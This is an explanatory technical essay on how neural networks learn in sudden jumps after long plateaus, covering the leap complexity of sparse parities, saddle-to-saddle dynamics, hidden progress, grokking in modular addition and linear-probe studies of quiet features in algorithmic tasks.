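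Gradient descent meets the same obstacle, even though it doesn't sort examples. In a two-layer network, each first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, and the second layer adds up the results. With 100 inputs, a typical starting weight has size 1/√100 = 0.1. The gradient for an input's weight is, up to constants, the average product of three things: the part of the target the network hasn't fitted yet, the input, and the slope of the curve at the neuron's current sum.

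For the weight on z₁, the monomial z₁ contributes z₁ × z₁ = 1. Nothing cancels, so the gradient has a size of about 1. For the weight on z₂, the monomial z₁z₂ contributes z₁z₂ × z₂ = z₁. This would average to zero if the slope were constant, but the slope varies slightly with z₁, in proportion to the neuron's weight on z₁, so the gradient is about 0.1. Each further variable in a monomial multiplies the gradient by another 0.1. Once the network has learned z₁, its weight on z₁ has grown from 0.1 to something closer to 1, which makes the gradient for z₂ ten times larger.

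| Weight on | At the start | After learning z₁ | After z₁ and z₂ | After z₁, z₂ and z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | | | |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 1 | | |
| z₃ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | |
| z₄ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The table gives the rough size of the gradient from the monomial that introduces each variable of the staircase. With the lone parity, the gradient for each of the four weights starts at 0.001, the value in the bottom left corner, because it is the product of the other three weights. No weight can grow first and increase the gradients for the rest.

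Even here, relevant and irrelevant inputs have different gradients. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, calculate that the gradient for an irrelevant input is smaller by another factor of *d*, or about 0.00001. But these gradients are averages over all possible inputs. A single example contributes a gradient with a size of about 1 and a nearly random sign, which is a thousand times larger than the average for a relevant input.

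### From the staircase property to the leap

The term "staircase" comes from *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021). A target function has this property if each of its monomials with two or more variables contains another of its monomials with exactly one variable fewer. Abbe and colleagues trained a five-layer network with 30 inputs on a ten-step staircase and separately, with the same settings, on the ten-variable monomial alone. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the monomial alone. Since the staircase includes that monomial, adding the other nine terms made it learnable.

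They also tracked how strongly the network's output correlated with each monomial during training. On the staircase, the monomials appeared in order from shortest to longest. Someone who knew what to measure would have seen nine precursors in the network's output before the last monomial appeared. On the lone monomial, none of these correlations rose.

This first definition was too strict. It excludes z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ because no monomial has three variables, even though the first four terms reveal every variable in the last. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, therefore required only that the monomials can be ordered so that each adds at most one variable not found in any earlier one. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ fails this condition because z₃z₄ adds two new variables at once. They proved that very wide two-layer networks can learn a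 target from a number of examples proportional to *d* only if it meets this condition. The condition is also sufficient, apart from rare coincidences among the coefficients.

When learning z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, a network first picks out the four inputs and then learns their four-way product. Partial products such as z₁z₂ don't help to predict the target, so a researcher who tested only for these as precursors could find none and wrongly conclude that the network had learned the whole function at once.

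In their 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no property with a number, the leap. Let S₁, …, S_m be the sets of variables in the target's monomials. Then

Leap = min over orderings of max over *i* of | S_*i* ∖ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_(*i*−1)) |

The bars count the variables in the *i*-th monomial that no earlier monomial contains. The maximum gives this count for the hardest step in a given ordering, and the minimum gives it for the ordering whose hardest step is easiest.

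- The parity z₁z₂z₃z₄ has one monomial and so one possible ordering, with four new variables at once. Its leap is 4.
- For z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, taking the short monomial first gives two new variables and then two more. Taking the long one first gives four. The leap is the smaller of the two maximums, 2.
- For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the order as written adds one, two and four variables. Going straight from z₁ to the longest monomial would add six. No ordering does better than 4, so the leap is 4.

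The four-term staircase has a leap of 1, as does every target with the merged-staircase property.

### How long a leap takes

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning takes *d*^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps of online gradient descent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Each step uses one new example.

The exponent comes from comparing how far signal and noise move a relevant weight during training. For the four-variable parity with 100 inputs, the signal is 0.001, so after *T* steps of size η it has moved the weight by about 0.001 × η*T*. This movement has to reach about 0.1, the weight's starting size, before it makes much difference. (Growth then speeds up, because the gradients depend on the weights.) Meanwhile the noise, about 1 per example, makes the weight wander by about η√*T*, which has to stay below 0.1. Both conditions can hold only if √*T* is at least 1,000, so training needs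 about a million steps of size about 0.0001. With *k* variables, the signal is *d*^(−(*k*−1)/2), and the same reasoning gives *d*^(*k*−1) steps. The exponent never falls below 1, because with fewer than about *d* examples the combined noise in all *d* weights would drown out the one that is growing.

With 100 inputs, the conjecture therefore gives about 10² steps for the staircase and 10⁶ for the parity. Adding z₁z₂ to the parity lowers its leap to 2 and the estimate to 10², so one extra term makes learning about ten thousand times faster. The staircase is still slightly easier than the modified parity because its learning time is proportional to *d*, whereas a leap of 2 adds logarithmic factors. This difference is why the 2022 result could separate the two.

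The same formula gives 10¹⁸ steps for a parity of ten variables, which would take about 30,000 years at a million steps a second. In this setting, a capability that required a very large leap would therefore never be learned in practice, so only fairly small leaps can produce observable late, sudden jumps.

To test the theory, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on a target with *d* = 100 inputs and four monomials, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. Each monomial contains the one before, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. They trained both layers together with a constant step size. The test error dropped sharply between plateaus. They report that the network learned the first monomial in roughly *d* steps, the second and third in *d*³ steps each, and the last in *d*⁴. All four coefficients are 1, so each monomial accounts for one unit of squared error, and the plateaus should lie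 near 3, 2 and 1.

A run at a single value of *d* can't establish an exponent, since an unknown constant could easily account for a factor of 100. In further experiments, they trained five-layer networks on the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ and varied *d* from 50 to 400. The plateaus became more pronounced as *d* grew, as expected. When they used z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, which has a leap of 1, the weights aligned with the relevant inputs quickly and there was no plateau.

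### Proofs and gaps

The 2023 proof covers a special case of the conjecture. The inputs follow a bell curve instead of being +1 or −1. Training adjusts the first of the network's two layers and then the second, with an extra step that keeps the first-layer weights from growing too large. The monomials are nested, and each adds at least two new variables. Abbe and colleagues prove the sequence of plateaus only when the leaps increase in size, and they have to change the step size between stages to get the predicted length for each plateau. Their simulation produced roughly those lengths with a constant step size, and they don't know why.

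The conjecture also allows exceptions, such as z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, which has a leap of 1. Its three inputs are interchangeable, so training gives them equal weights in each neuron, and according to the paper, making those weights unequal takes many more steps. Such exceptions require exact relationships among the coefficients, so a target with randomly chosen coefficients is almost never one. But symmetry is common in tasks people care about. For instance, reordering the three inputs to the carry in binary addition doesn't change the result.

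One result in the paper shows that a capability need not have a precursor in the activations that a linear probe for the answer could detect. If training on a single monomial stops well before the predicted time and the network is narrow enough, no choice of second-layer weights can turn the first-layer activations into a useful prediction. The second layer is a linear readout, so a linear probe for the answer would also fail. At that point, each first-layer weight has moved by less than its starting size.

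Abbe and colleagues show that correlational query algorithms, which never look at individual examples, can't find the relevant inputs sooner by using gradients more cleverly. Such an algorithm chooses a function and learns the average of that function times the target, with a small error. The gradient of the squared loss consists of averages like this, apart from terms that don't involve the target. If the target is one of the 3.9 million possible four-variable parities, any function the algorithm chooses can correlate noticeably with only a few of them, because they are all uncorrelated with each other. For all the others, the average is zero to within the error, so each query eliminates only a few candidates.

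This argument gives a lower bound of about *d*^Leap for inputs of +1 and −1. That matches the conjectured total computing time when the leap is 2 or more, since each of the *d*^(Leap−1) steps takes about *d* operations per neuron. For bell-curve inputs, the proven bound is only *d*^(Leap/2).

The difficulty comes from the training method, not the data. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently. Each example of a noiseless parity is a linear equation in binary arithmetic, so with 100 inputs, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to identify the parity. They add that query bounds are only weakly linked to real training. The bounds assume errors that an adversary could choose, while real gradient noise comes from the examples themselves. Earlier researchers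 had also built a highly artificial network that learned parities by ordinary gradient descent.

Barzilai and Shamir then proved a lower bound without using queries. For normally distributed inputs and a simplified loss, unmodified gradient descent needs about *d*^(*k*−1) steps before the loss changes noticeably, where *k* is the degree of the lowest-order pattern in the target. The result covers two-layer networks and, under further conditions, deeper ones. The bound applies only to the first plateau, but the leap also has to account for later plateaus, after the network has learned some of the inputs.

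*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can learn a *k*-variable parity of +1 and −1 inputs from about *d*^(*k*−1) examples, using a training method that keeps only the sign of each gradient. This matches the conjectured rate for a single jump, but the result does not cover a sequence of jumps.

The staircase pattern also appears under quite different training, with a few large steps on very large batches. In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024) compared the targets z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃ after a single step on the first layer, when that layer had found only z₁. The step let the second layer fit z₁z₂ as well in the first target, but for the second target it gave no improvement over random first-layer weights, because z₂z₃ has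 no connection to z₁.

Training both layers together is much harder to analyze. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, analyzed part of this problem for an infinitely wide network whose second layer learns faster than its first. For a target that depends on one direction in the input, they proved that the network learns the target's constant part and then its linear part on the timescales that earlier work had predicted. They could analyze only the beginning of the quadratic stage, when a small fraction of the neurons grow a lot while the others rearrange to preserve what the network has already learned. Each stage therefore keeps affecting the next, so treating a stage as finished when the next one begins gives the wrong dynamics.

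These results support parts of the conjecture, but no one has proved the full version, in which both layers of an ordinary network learn several monomials in sequence from +1 and −1 inputs.

### From sparse functions to text

Text does not satisfy the assumption that inputs are fair and independent, and this can make the leap much smaller. Suppose each input is +1 three-quarters of the time, so that it averages 0.5. The parity z₁z₂z₃z₄ then averages 0.5³ = 0.125 when z₁ is +1 and −0.125 when z₁ is −1. Each input alone therefore weakly predicts the parity, and the leap drops from 4 to 1.

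Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) proved in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* that if each input has its own random bias, then with high probability a two-layer network can learn any given target that depends on only a few inputs from about *d*² examples, whatever the target's leap was with fair inputs. Any particular set of biases still has hard targets, but they are rare. They also trained a network with 50 inputs on z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆. With fair inputs the error had clear plateaus, which gradually disappeared as the biases grew.

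The guaranteed number of training steps includes a large hidden constant, about 1,000 for four relevant inputs and biases of up to 0.5 in either direction. With 100 inputs, this outweighs the gain from replacing *d*³ with *d*². The constant is a worst case, and the experiment shows that the practical benefit can be large. Still, small biases leave something close to a plateau. With an average of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the parity's correlation with z₁ is only 0.001.

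Words also depend on each other. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) studies an artificial language in which noisy copies of a symbol at the root of a tree pass down the branches to the leaves, which form the text. The resulting correlations stretch over short and long distances, as they do in real language, and the paper notes that sparse parities have no such structure. Correlations could make learning easier by giving partial clues, or harder because an irrelevant word that often occurs with a relevant one will look useful. The paper is about how much context a model needs and doesn't settle which effect is stronger during training.

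The next assumption is that few inputs matter. The leap measures how many new inputs a network has to find but doesn't account for the work of combining them. That is reasonable for four relevant inputs, which have 16 combinations of values, but 40 have about a trillion. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that a target with many relevant inputs can have a leap of 1 and still be hard to learn, because single-input terms reveal all the inputs but the network still has to learn a huge product of them.

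Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, require each new monomial to be a product of a few that the network already has. In their main example, the first layer learns products of two inputs, the next multiplies these to get products of four, and so on up to the product of all *d* inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this takes ten levels. They proved that a deep network can learn such targets efficiently if it is trained one layer at a time. Under some conditions on the weights and activation functions, networks with a fixed number of layers can't even approximate these targets when *d* is large. The leap in this example is only 2, however large *d* is, so it doesn't measure most of what the network has to build.

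Squared loss is probably a less serious difference, at least for parities. Language models instead minimize −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability they give the correct token. For an answer *y* of +1 or −1, the equivalent loss is ln(1 + e^(−*yf*)), where *f* is the network's output. At the start of training, *f* is near zero, so the derivative with respect to *f* is about −*y*/2 for this loss and about −*y* for squared loss, ½(*y* − *f*)². These differ only by a constant factor, so changing the loss gives the network no new information during the first plateau. Using a new example at every step is also fairly realistic, because pretraining usually makes few passes over its data.

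A language model learns many targets at once, which could remove leaps that each target would have if learned alone. In binary addition, the written digit has a leap of 3, while the carry depends on the same three inputs but has a leap of 1. A network that has to predict both could find the inputs by learning the carry and then use them for the digit. Similarly, a skill that looks like a lone parity could be easy for a model that has already found the inputs it depends on while learning something else.

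This also means that a skill's leap depends on what counts as an input. The first layer of a language model takes tokens as inputs, but later layers take features computed by earlier layers. If a network already computes whether the two binary digits differ, which is z₁z₂, the written digit is the product of that feature and the carry, and its leap falls from 3 to 2. To work out the leap of a real capability, a researcher would need to know which features the model had when it began to learn that capability.

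## What happens inside a network while its loss stands still

The earlier example of a skill whose strength is the product of two weights has an exact solution. Let a model's output be the product *ab*, and let the correct output be 1, so that the loss is (1 − *ab*)²/2. Both weights start at the same small positive value, such as 0.001. If the training steps are very small, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient:

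d*a*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *ab*)

d*b*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *ab*)

The weights start equal and follow the same rule, so they stay equal, and *a*² = *b*² = *ab*. Writing *s* for *ab*, the product rule gives

d*s*/d*t* = (*a*² + *b*²)(1 − *s*) = 2*s*(1 − *s*)

While *s* is tiny, 1 − *s* is almost 1, so *s* grows by a factor of about 7.4 per unit of time. More exactly, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) rises by 2 per unit of time throughout training. Starting from *s* = 10⁻⁶, the output therefore takes ½ ln(10⁶), or about 6.9 time units, to reach one half. The rise from 10% to 90% takes only ln 9, or about 2.2 time units.

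| Time | Output *s* | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.500 |
| 2.3 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| 5.8 | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 8.0 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

By time 4.6, the output has grown ten-thousandfold, but the loss has fallen by only 2%. No new process starts when the loss drops, and the output's proportional growth is slowing by then. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau without changing the speed of the drop. From *s* = 10⁻¹², the wait before the drop doubles to 13.8, but the output's rise still takes 2.2.

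The plateau comes from multiplying weights together. A model with a single weight *c*, starting at zero, and a loss of (1 − *c*)²/2 has no plateau, and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0.07 in the first unit of time. If *c* is instead the product of two weights, changing one barely affects the loss while the other is near zero. With three weights, each starting at 0.001, the loss stays nearly flat for about 1,000 units of time, and *c* then rises from 10% to 90% of its final value in about 2 units.

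The loss in the two-weight model is never exactly flat. It falls from 0.499999 to 0.4999 in the first 2.3 units. A precise enough measurement could detect this drop, but in real training, random variation between batches of examples would usually hide such a small change.

### From saddle to saddle

The point *a* = *b* = 0 is a saddle, where both gradients are zero but moving the two weights in the same direction lowers the loss. A larger network can pass near a series of saddles, and its loss plateaus near each one. Saxe and colleagues described this in 2014 for linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by successive tables of weights.

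Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe the same process in more kinds of two-layer network, provided the weights start very small. During a plateau, some neurons are active and have already fitted as much of the target as they can. The rest are dormant, with weights close to zero. Their outputs are too small to affect the loss noticeably, so dormant neurons change independently of one another.

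Training changes a dormant neuron according to its utility, which is the average product of its output and the part of the target that the active neurons haven't fitted. The neuron's weights turn toward the direction with the highest utility, and the neuron grows as it turns. It can point in almost the right direction long before it is large enough to lower the loss. When one neuron becomes large enough, the loss drops and the active neurons readjust. This changes what remains to be fitted, and therefore which directions have high utility for the remaining dormant neurons.

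Adding up a neuron's utility over time shows when it should become active, so the theory predicts the timing and size of each drop in the loss. Kunin and colleagues proved that these predictions become exact for one very simple type of network as the starting weights shrink to zero. For the other types, they rely partly on simulations, which agree closely with the theory.

One of their examples is addition modulo 20, where 15 + 8 gives 3. They represented each number by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern made of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves one at a time, strongest first. Their formula gives expected drops in the loss of 5, 1.25 and 0.31. It also gives a minimum wait for each wave, and halving a wave's strength makes that minimum eight times longer, other things being equal.

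This stepwise pattern requires some parts of the solution to grow much earlier than others. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) attribute this difference in timing to the data in some networks and to the starting weights in others.

In linear networks, the loss plateaus because some patterns in the data link inputs to answers more strongly than others. The weights for a pattern of strength σ grow roughly as e^(σ*t*). Suppose two patterns have strengths of 1 and 0.5, and the weights for both start at 0.001. The stronger pattern's weights reach 1 after 6.9 time units. By then the weaker pattern's weights have grown 32-fold, but the product of two of them still adds only about 0.001 to the output. They need another 6.9 units to reach 1. The loss therefore drops twice, although the weaker pattern's weights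 have been growing steadily since the start of training.

In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in language models, the cause is the starting weights. An attention head's proportional growth rate increases with its size, so small differences widen. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation d*v*/d*t* = *v*². If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the smaller one has reached only 0.08 when the larger one reaches 1. The larger head's lead has grown from 11% to a factor of twelve, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed at 11%.

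Zhang and colleagues checked these explanations by changing the data and the width of the networks. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the largest starting values were then closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Making all the patterns in the data equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention.

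When the patterns are equally strong, a linear network learns them all at once. Each pattern would have lowered the loss by itself, so the target has no large leap. A single jump therefore doesn't show that the parts of a skill are useful only in combination, because the parts may have grown at the same rate.

At each saddle, the network computes something that a smaller network could also compute. For example, two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and could be replaced by one. The loss drops again when training brings another neuron or head into use. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the dynamics only for certain two-layer networks, although some deeper ones behaved similarly in simulations. Large random starting weights generally prevent these plateaus, so the theory doesn't imply that every network learns in stages.

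### Hidden progress on parities

A parity is a harder case because its relevant weights depend on each other from the start, like the three weights multiplied together above. Training might find the relevant inputs by changing the weights at random until they reach the right combination, in which case there would be no precursor to find.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many types of network, including small transformers, to learn parities of two to four variables hidden among 10 to 30 inputs. With a suitable learning rate, every type learned the parities within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials, though a few types needed larger batches. In almost all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly.

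Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start. If the search were blind, about 7% of the runs, or some 67,000, would have finished within a tenth of the median time. When they repeated training from the same starting weights with different examples, the learning times were similar, so the starting weights largely determined how long a run would take. Making the network wider also helped less than it would if each extra neuron were another random chance to succeed.

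Learning times still varied widely between runs, and some were far longer than the median, so large differences between seeds can arise without blind search. To tell whether a network is searching blindly, a researcher needs to look at the shape of the distribution of learning times or rerun training from the same starting weights.

Barak and colleagues explain the progress using a single neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose there are five inputs, the correct answer is x₁x₂, and every weight starts at 1. This neuron can't compute the answer, but with a simple loss that rewards agreement between the output and the answer, the average gradient raises the weights on x₁ and x₂ at a rate of 3/16 and lowers the other three at a rate of 1/16.

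The difference arises because each weight's gradient depends on the answer times that weight's input. For the weight on x₁, the product is x₁x₂ × x₁ = x₂, which predicts fairly well whether the neuron's sum is positive. For the weight on x₃, it is x₁x₂x₃, which is a weaker predictor. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. The gap shrinks as the number of inputs or relevant variables grows, but it distinguishes the relevant inputs from the first step, even though no single input predicts the answer.

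They proved that, for one setup, the relevant inputs stand out after a single step if each batch contains enough examples, around *n*^*k* for *k* relevant variables among *n* inputs. With small batches, the noise in each gradient is much larger than the difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant inputs, so that difference takes many steps to have an effect. They also analyzed an idealized network that multiplies *k* sums together. For *k* = 4, the fraction of training time remaining after the error drops below 49% is at most proportional to 1/*n*, so when *n* is large, almost all the training happens while the network is still close to guessing. Their proofs don't cover ordinary networks trained on small batches, although these also learned the parities.

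To observe the progress directly, they plotted the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose throughout the plateau and differed clearly from the same measurement on a network trained on random answers. The weights can therefore show progress toward a leap of three or four variables before the score does. This can happen even when the activations contain nothing a linear probe could use to predict the answer, as Abbe and colleagues proved for narrow networks early in training.

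### Delayed generalization in modular addition

A plateau can also occur after a network has learned its training examples perfectly. In experiments with small training sets, Barak and colleagues saw networks reach zero training error long before they performed well on new inputs. Power and colleagues had reported this delay in 2022 and named it grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

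Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network did the addition. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds numbers by combining their rotations. It uses five circles with different step sizes, which the researchers call key frequencies. Adding 1 turns the position by 14/113 of a full circle on one of them and by 35/113 on another. The network gives the highest score to the candidate answer whose position best matches the sum across all five circles.

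The network needs more than one circle to single out the right answer. With steps of 14/113 of a turn, a candidate that is 8 too high is off by 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a perfect match. With steps of 35/113, the same candidate lies nearly opposite the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from the network's output, it did no better than chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

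They used this result to examine earlier checkpoints with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the circular method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It stays low when the network has memorized the pairs, because memorization doesn't require those frequencies, but rises if the network comes to rely on the circular method.

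For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary loss barely changed on either the training pairs or the unseen ones. But the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was increasingly getting its training answers from the circles. The loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, by which point the circular method was already in place. In this final phase, the network mostly lost what remained of the memorized solution, which had presumably been interfering with its answers to new pairs.

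Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, drives this change. Once the training answers are right, the gradient of the ordinary loss is very small, and weight decay favors whichever method needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, the networks never generalized. This plateau therefore has a different cause from the one in the two-weight model, where only the loss gradient changes the weights. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) reports the same delay in a learning algorithm that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent.

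Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize everything first. Nanda later reviewed the blog post that preceded the paper, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), and warned that grokking can mislead people about how language models learn. Grokking needs many repetitions of the same data and finely balanced settings, and with slightly more or less data a network generalizes or memorizes immediately. However, the loss can still drop sharply without memorization. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the losses on training and unseen pairs fell together, sharply and after a delay.

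### Features that appear before the loss drops

The evidence so far comes mostly from a network's weights, or from its output after researchers remove parts of it. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for recognizable intermediate steps in the activations. They trained small transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, several graph problems, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. They never trained a network on the same example twice, which rules out the memorization phase of grokking.

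One study varied the amount of computation across 18,544 training runs and recorded the best loss achieved with each amount. Six tasks showed a clear jump. In four of them, including addition, the loss stayed roughly constant and then fell almost to zero. In multiplication and breadth-first search, it declined slowly before falling much faster. (Breadth-first search visits the points of a network in order of distance from a starting point.) The study also found sudden drops in loss within single training runs.

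For each task, they chose features from a standard algorithm, such as the carry in addition or the queue in breadth-first search, which lists the points still to be visited. They trained linear probes at every layer and token position on 10,000 examples that the network had not seen, and tested them on another 1,000. For each position, they kept the probe that did best on its own training data. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure on networks with random weights.

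Probes for several features beat the baseline while the task loss was still flat or falling slowly. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features, and call those that appear during or after the drop in loss loud features. Quiet features generally appeared first at early token positions in the addition, multiplication and largest-sum tasks, but in breadth-first search they appeared first at late positions.

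Binary addition shows how a network could learn the carry while its loss barely changes. As explained earlier, each written digit is the product of two input digits and a carry, so the carry usually doesn't help until the network combines it with both digits. Averaging may also be part of the reason. In 16-bit addition, the answer has 17 digits, and getting the first one completely right would lower the average loss by only about 6%. The network writes the lowest digit first, and carries are rarer in the low columns. Ignoring the carry gives the right second digit 75% of the time, but this falls to 62.5% for the third and approaches 50% after that. The network can therefore lower its loss more on the early digits without using the carry, which may be why it learned their features first. Scoring each digit separately might reveal some progress that is hard to see in the average loss.

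To test whether the networks used these features, Naidu and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, so the probe could no longer favor either answer. As a control, they removed a random direction, which usually did less damage. In breadth-first search on 11 points, removing the queue feature lowered accuracy by 43.6 percentage points. In the largest-sum task with 64 numbers, removing the feature for whether the previous number is negative lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. The table gives the changes in accuracy for arithmetic, also in percentage points.

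| Task | Without the carry | Without the next digit of the first number |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| 32-bit addition | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64-bit addition | −75.1 | −6.4 |
| 16-bit multiplication | −20.3 | −0.05 |

The results for the carry are strong and consistent, but removing the next digit of the first number did nothing in 16-bit addition, almost destroyed performance at 32 bits, and did modest damage at 64. A probe can evidently read a feature that the network doesn't need, at least not where the probe found it. A zero in the table doesn't prove that the digit is irrelevant, because the network may hold a second copy or look it up again from the input in a later layer.

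In the first version of their paper, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported that removing the carry from a network trained on 16-bit addition raised its loss from below 10⁻⁹ to 0.03. The network had already mastered the task before the removal, so the result shows only that the finished skill depends on the carry. To show that the jump also depended on the network having learned the carry during the plateau, someone would have to suppress the carry during training and see whether the jump came later or not at all.

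The 2025 version also reported that features did not always appear in the order an algorithm needs them. Breadth-first search, for example, has to find a point's neighbors before it can update the queue, but some pairs of features with this kind of dependence seemed to appear at the same time. The 2026 version doesn't list this among its main findings. The network may use a different algorithm from the textbook one, or the measurements may have been too far apart to show which feature appeared first.

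Many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss had dropped, although the probes still did better than on random networks. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the larger training runs may have found other ways to represent the same information. If so, comparing a small and a fully trained network could miss an intermediate feature that was clearest between them. (How far to trust probes in full-scale language models is a separate problem.)

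### Measures found in hindsight

Barez and colleagues' point about hindsight leads to the objection that researchers may find hidden progress only because they already know where training will end. Nanda and colleagues, for example, tracked the five frequencies that the finished network used, out of the 56 available in addition modulo 113. Those frequencies ended up large, so they must have grown at some point.

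The restricted and excluded losses changed gradually, starting thousands of epochs before the loss on unseen pairs changed at epoch 9,400. If the network had found the circular method all at once, both would have stayed flat until then. Choosing the frequencies after training therefore doesn't undermine the finding that a precursor existed, but it does mean that nobody could have calculated either measure during the run.

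The measures in this section differ a lot in how much they require someone to know.

| Measure | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (Nanda and colleagues) | Only the current weights |
| Largest change in any weight (Barak and colleagues) | The starting weights, and a run on random answers for comparison |
| Utility of dormant neurons (Kunin and colleagues) | The current weights and the correct answers |
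| Probes for carries or queues (Naidu and colleagues) | A standard algorithm for the task |
| Restricted and excluded loss (Nanda and colleagues) | The key frequencies of the finished network |

In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize the existing measures for grokking as cumbersome and lacking a theory of why they work. They propose using the average distance between the network's internal representations of consecutive numbers, such as 41 and 42, and report that it closely follows the loss on unseen pairs. This measure doesn't require the finished network's frequencies, but it assumes that consecutive numbers should end up close together, which makes sense only for this kind of task. Even there, the assumption is questionable, because consecutive numbers are between 45 and 166 degrees apart on the five circles that Nanda and colleagues found. In that network,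 the distance would presumably shrink mainly because weight decay makes all the representations smaller.

Measures that require less knowledge also tend to be less informative. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the circles were forming, but a falling sum doesn't show which skill the network will gain, or whether it will gain one at all. Nanda and colleagues also measured how strongly the weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. This measure requires knowing only that frequencies are the right way to describe the network, but it didn't rise sharply until the final phase, when the loss on unseen pairs was already dropping.

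None of the measures for grokking or for the ten algorithmic tasks predicts when a jump will happen. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to tell how far a measure must move before behavior changes. The theory of Kunin and colleagues does predict the timing, but it applies to two-layer networks with very small starting weights and a known target.

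## What turns a large jump into small steps

The estimate of 10¹⁸ steps for a ten-variable parity assumed that the inputs are fair and independent, that training uses each example once, that the loss is squared error, and that the network sees only the final answer. Changing any one of these can give gradient descent a useful signal much earlier. Language-model training departs from all four to some degree, so a skill that looks like one large jump in theory may be learned in a series of small steps.

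### Using the same examples twice

When a model is trained with squared error and its output is still near zero, gradient descent responds to averages of the answer *y* times some function of the inputs. Those averages can miss how the answer depends on the inputs. Suppose *y* = *z*³ − 3*z*, where *z* is a hidden weighted sum of many inputs and follows a bell curve with variance 1. The average of *y* × *z* is 3 − 3 = 0, so the answer seems unrelated to *z*. But the average of *y*³ × *z* is 324, so a learner that cubed the answers first would find the link immediately.

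Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that gradient descent produces a similar effect on its own when it uses the same batch twice. In the first step, each example adds its inputs to a neuron's weights, scaled in proportion to its answer, *y*. When the same example is used again, the neuron's weighted sum has shifted by an amount that depends on *y*, because a long list of inputs overlaps strongly with itself. The slope of the neuron's curve then depends on *y* too, so the second gradient contains averages involving *y*², *y*³ and higher powers. A fresh example barely overlaps with the old ones, so its sum has no such shift.

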